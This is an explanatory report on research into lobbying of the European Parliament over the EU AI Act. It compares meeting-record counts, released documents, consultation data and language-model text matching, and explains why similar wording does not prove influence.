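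Informal contact is a further difficulty, because only the lobbyist and the rapporteur may know about it. If the rapporteur uses a suggestion made over coffee, the lobbyist belongs on the list even without an appointment. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, drew attention to a study by Reclaim Finance, another campaign group, which counted 22,158 entries to the Parliament by lobbyists over 16 weeks in late 2025. More than 60% of the visits by fossil fuel lobbyists had no link to any declared meeting. Some of those visitors may have come for a public hearing or to see an official, so the figure does not measure hidden lobbying of members. It is also stronger evidence of problems with meeting records than with declarations of input.

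Meeting records could serve as a partial check on the declarations, but members keep them unevenly. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, written for Transparency International EU, Porche (2025) reported that members had published more than 30,000 meetings in the new Parliament's first year, but 88 members had published none. For about half of the meetings, members had typed in the organisation's name by hand without linking it to the transparency register, which makes the records hard to match with other data. Porche also called the existing sanctions, such as reprimands, unfit for purpose. Eunews (2025) reported that from September 2025 the Parliament's senior officials also had to declare meetings on current bills, including meetings with member states, which members' declarations of input leave out.

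The Parliament still enforces the rules itself. The constitutional affairs committee had wanted three non-voting outside experts on the advisory committee, but the plenary limited it to sitting members. Eight EU institutions agreed in 2024 to set up a joint ethics body. According to *Afco vote ethics body* (Freund, 2025), a Green member's account of a committee vote on 14 May 2025, the EPP and three groups to its right defeated a rule change to speed up the body's launch, by 17 votes to 13.

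## How researchers have studied lobbying on the AI Act

Searches for the report number, the phrase "legislative footprint" and the rapporteurs' names found no study that uses Kolaja's or Cutajar's input list. One may still exist, particularly among student theses, which are hard to search. For instance, Luiss University in Rome lets only registered users open Terzoli's *The influence of lobbying on EU digital policy* (2025), a master's thesis partly about lobbying in the Parliament. The lists may have attracted little interest because they contain only names.

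Researchers studying lobbying on the AI Act have instead relied on records of members' meetings, documents that public authorities released on request, answers to a public consultation, and interviews. Computer scientists have also developed a way to compare lobbyists' papers with lawmakers' words, though they tested it on an earlier Parliament.

### Meeting records

The best-known figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. It has an interest in showing that business lobbied heavily, but it explains how it counted, so others can check its results.

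*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023), written for the group, used data from Parltrack, which collects records from the Parliament's website. On 16 January 2023 Parltrack found 35,287 published meetings between members and lobbyists. Schyns counted a meeting as being about AI if its entry mentioned artificial intelligence in any language or named the Parliament's temporary committee on the subject. This produced 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Of these meetings, 391 were with companies and 174 with trade associations, for a total of 565 (56%) with business interests. Another 257 were with academics, think tanks and civil society, and 154 with public bodies. Schyns could not classify the remaining 36.

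As with Cutajar's list, the business share depends on whether public bodies count. Without them, it rises to 565 of 858 meetings, or 66%.

The figure of 565 is often misdescribed. In an article about the study, the business news site PYMNTS refers to "at least 565 meetings" on the AI Act. Schyns counted meetings on AI in general from 2019 onwards, and the Commission only proposed the act in April 2021. The count also stops four months before the responsible committees voted, so it leaves out the last stage of their negotiations.

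Corporate Europe Observatory's follow-up, *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, covers that stage. Parltrack collected the records for it again on 12 October, by which time members had published 277 meetings on AI for 2023. Of these, 185 (67%) were with companies and trade associations. The group's press release, *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, gives the share as 66% and again describes the meetings as being about the AI Act. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the plenary vote in June, and the other 52 came too late to affect the Parliament's report.

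Lobbying peaked in March 2023, with 67 meetings. That month Benifei and Tudorache proposed to classify systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings with members, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Both input lists predate this peak.

The two collections also show that some members publish their meetings late. By October 2023 Parltrack had 38,922 meetings from before 2023, at least 3,635 more than in January. Better data collection may explain some of the difference, but late entries probably explain much of it. The figures for 2023 are therefore likely to be incomplete too, and the apparent rise in the business share from 56% to 67% could shrink or grow as members publish more meetings.

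Some meetings were never published. Schyns reports that some members with a duty to publish their meetings did so only after an inquiry for the study. Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, shadow rapporteurs for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, still published none. A member's assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants, who do the drafting and had no duty to publish their meetings.

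It is hard to tell whether these gaps make the recorded business share too high or too low. The centre-right EPP and the liberal Renew group had 61% of the recorded meetings with companies but only 23% of those with civil society. The true business share would be higher than recorded if members on the right are less likely to publish their meetings than members on the left, and lower if civil society groups deal with assistants more often than companies do.

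Some widely quoted figures cover lobbying of the Commission, not the Parliament. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84, or 87%, were with business. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the business share for that year at 78%, without giving the number of meetings. The later figure may include the end of the year, which the earlier one could not.

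In a University of Twente thesis, *Who has access?*, Kappert (2023) used statistical models to examine which interest groups gained access to the Parliament and the Commission on the AI Act. The data came from the transparency register and Integrity Watch, a database of published meetings. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* provides an open dataset of members' meetings since 2019 that anyone could use to repeat the campaign group's counts.

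### Released documents and interviews

Meeting records rarely show what a lobbyist asked for. Schyns therefore requested documents from the Commission and the Swedish government and obtained emails, minutes and position papers. Members of the Parliament do not have to answer such requests about their meetings, so the documents mostly show what companies told other institutions.

A few members described their meetings voluntarily. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics staff had argued for voluntary commitments. Her account is more informative than an entry in a meeting record, but it is only one side of the conversation, told by a member who wanted stricter rules.

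Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment. BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft helped to found, argued that covering general-purpose AI (systems with many possible uses, such as the models behind chatbots) would burden developers large and small, since most of its uses were low-risk. Schyns had suggested that Allied for Startups was speaking for its sponsors, who include Google and Meta. The group said it formed its positions in consultation with its member associations.

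For a master's thesis in Lisbon, *De forma é que o lobby influencia a regulamentação tecnológica*, Belo (2025) interviewed five people, including people at organisations that monitor lobbying and an employee of a large technology company. Belo also used official documents, press articles and academic work, and concludes that lobbying played a decisive part in the AI Act. But Belo set out to prove that lobbying works, and five interviews are too few to test that idea against other explanations.

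### What organisations told the Commission

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) examined what organisations wanted from the law, whether or not those organisations ever met a lawmaker. They used answers to a public consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, they excluded 460 without an identifiable author, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of the remaining 505.

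The questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and his colleagues averaged six answers on the dangers of AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, into a score for concern. They averaged six more, on mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for strictness. They used regression models to estimate a typical score for each type of organisation.

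| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried than the other types and wanted looser rules, but it still considered mandatory requirements important, with a score of 4.18. The gap between business and the other types was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

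This makes it harder to treat a company's name on the input lists as a sign that it opposed regulation, but it doesn't establish what companies wanted by 2022. A company can easily support "human oversight" in a questionnaire and might still fight the clause that defines it. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so it couldn't cover the later dispute over general-purpose AI.

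### Matching lobby papers with lawmakers' words

A computer can look for similarities between lobbyists' demands and lawmakers' words if both are public. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) does this for the 2014 to 2019 Parliament, whose term ended before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

The researchers downloaded 766,437 documents from the websites of associations, trade unions and NGOs on the transparency register. They kept those in English and trained a program to recognise position papers, which left 48,970 papers from 2,558 organisations. They then used ChatGPT to summarise each paper in three or four sentences. They also collected 51,432 plenary speeches by lawmakers, translated them into English by machine and summarised them in the same way.

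Amendments needed an extra step because a one-word change can have a large legal effect that is hard to see out of context. The team gave a language model the old and new wording and asked it to write a sentence for a lobbyist who wanted the change. The model correctly treated a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a duty into a recommendation. It tended to invent things when an amendment added or deleted a whole article, so the team kept only the 88,853 amendments that altered existing text.

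Another program turned each summary into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The program scores how closely two vectors align, with a maximum of 1 when their directions are identical. The score for a lawmaker and an organisation is the highest score among their pairs of texts.

Texts on the same subject can score as similar even when they take opposite positions. A speech supporting the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and a position paper opposing it had a similarity score of 0.904. In a refined version of the method, the team therefore added a model that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, and discarded pairs for which contradiction was more likely.

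There is no list of proven cases of influence to test the results against, so Suresh and colleagues used two substitutes. The first was 8,754 pairs of a lawmaker and an organisation in which one had retweeted the other, and the second was 1,365 pairs that had met, according to records from the following term. They measured how often the method gave a linked pair a higher score than an unlinked one. The refined method, applied to speeches, did so 76% of the time for retweets and 77% for meetings, compared with 50% for guessing.

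Part of that success is possible without reading the texts. Multiplying the number of a lawmaker's amendments by the number of an organisation's position papers gives 65% for retweets and 72% for meetings, because active lawmakers and active lobbyists are more likely to interact. Reading the texts improves on these results, but only slightly for meetings.

The method is also much better at finding patterns than at identifying individual cases. At the threshold the team chose, it detected about a third of the retweet links and wrongly flagged 5% of the unlinked pairs. The 666 lawmakers and 1,676 organisations with Twitter accounts form about 1.1 million pairs. At those rates, the method would flag some 58,000 of them, of which only about one in twenty had a retweet link. Many of the others may well have agreed on something without retweeting each other. Still, a journalist who called a single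 flagged pair a case of influence would be taking a large risk. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues published results only for whole groups, and they state that a link does not necessarily mean that a lobby influenced the lawmaker.

The group-level results are plausible. Social and environmental organisations were closer to the left, and technology, agriculture and pharmaceutical lobbies were closer to the right. The method would have a serious gap if applied to the AI Act, because it excludes individual companies on the grounds that they seldom publish position papers. All nine companies on the 2023 input lists, including Google and Huawei, would be left out.

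### Google in each kind of source

The sources differ in what they can establish about a single organisation.

| Source | Names the lawmaker | Gives a date | Shows what the organisation wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input lists | Yes | No | No |
| Meeting records | Yes | Yes | Usually only the topic |
| Released documents | Rarely | Yes | Yes, sometimes word for word |
| Consultation answers | No | Yes | Yes, on set questions |
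| Text matching | Yes | Yes, for each text | Yes, if the organisation published a paper |

Google is on Cutajar's list, so she received input from the company on the transport committee's opinion. Using meeting records, Schyns counted 28 meetings on AI between Google and members by January 2023, more than for any other organisation. BEUC came second with 18. The top ten also included EDRi and Huawei, which are both on Kolaja's list, and Microsoft, Siemens, Meta and Bosch, which are on neither list. The published totals do not show how many of Google's meetings, if any, were with Cutajar.

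To learn what Google wanted, researchers have to consult its public statements and the released documents. At an April 2022 conference that Google sponsored, and where Benifei and Voss also appeared, a Google vice-president argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk AI. The vice-president said the duties should instead fall on companies that adapted a model to a risky task. In a paper sent to the Commission and dated 11 July 2022, Google repeated that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and called some of the requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

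Several amendments proposed in the Parliament were similar. Members of Renew wanted the original providers of general-purpose AI to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conservative ECR group proposed that being general-purpose should not by itself bring a system under the act. The Greens and the Left instead proposed treating any system without a fixed use as high-risk.

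Members had tabled their amendments by June 2022, so they could not have copied them from a paper dated 11 July. But they could have heard the same arguments from Google earlier, in a meeting or at the April conference.

The text the Parliament adopted gave Google part of what it wanted by not classifying general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. But a new article required providers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks and, for models that generate content, to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Google later asked governments to remove the copyright requirement, which it called "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

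There is much less documentary evidence of BEUC's lobbying, even though BEUC is on both input lists. Schyns set out to document lobbying by large American technology companies, and most of the papers that the study reproduces are theirs. A researcher who looked as persistently for BEUC's letters might find as many matches between its demands and the Parliament's text.

### Why similar wording does not prove influence

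A sentence found in both a Google paper and an adopted amendment could have reached both documents from another source. Svenja Hahn, a Renew shadow rapporteur, justified her group's amendment on general-purpose AI partly by saying that it followed a proposal in the Council. In September 2022, the US government sent the Council's Czech presidency a paper in which it described duties for all providers as burdensome and "in some cases impossible". Google had said much the same two months earlier. A member who used that phrase might have taken it from Google, the US government or a colleague.

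Lobbyists also adjust their demands to what lawmakers are already considering. In October 2023 Microsoft told governments in a paper that the act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Negotiators were then discussing a separate tier for such models, and the press reported these discussions four days after the date on the paper. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside information. If so, the paper's resemblance to the negotiators' plan shows that Microsoft had good access, but the company may have got the idea from the negotiators.

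Even word-for-word copying shows only where an amendment's wording came from, not whether it persuaded anyone, and an amendment still needs a majority before it changes the Parliament's position. While the Parliament was working on the EU's data protection law, the website LobbyPlag identified amendments that members had copied from lobbyists. According to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), one member tabled more than 150 amendments to weaken the bill, many of them copied, and later said he had not known that his assistant had submitted them.

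Lobbying can also influence a law without leaving matching words in its text. For example, a company may persuade a rapporteur to drop a planned amendment before it is published.

Judgements of success also depend on the starting point. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the lobbying of early 2023 successful because the Parliament abandoned the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) uses similar evidence, including position papers and lobbying records, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Wang finds that EU lawmakers resisted the large multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only in the later talks with governments, after European start-ups such as Mistral AI had won national support.

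Both accounts fit the sequence of texts. The Parliament's final position was weaker than the strictest ideas under discussion in early 2023, but it went much further than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose AI. Determining how much Google changed would require knowing what the committees would have adopted without it. Successive drafts, dated emails with proposed wording, and interviews with the assistants who did the drafting would narrow the possibilities. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a Leiden master's thesis, compares the consultation answers of 2020 with the law adopted in 2024. This comparison can show which ideas survived, but because the Parliament's report came between those two points, it cannot alone show whether an idea survived because of the Parliament or in spite of it.
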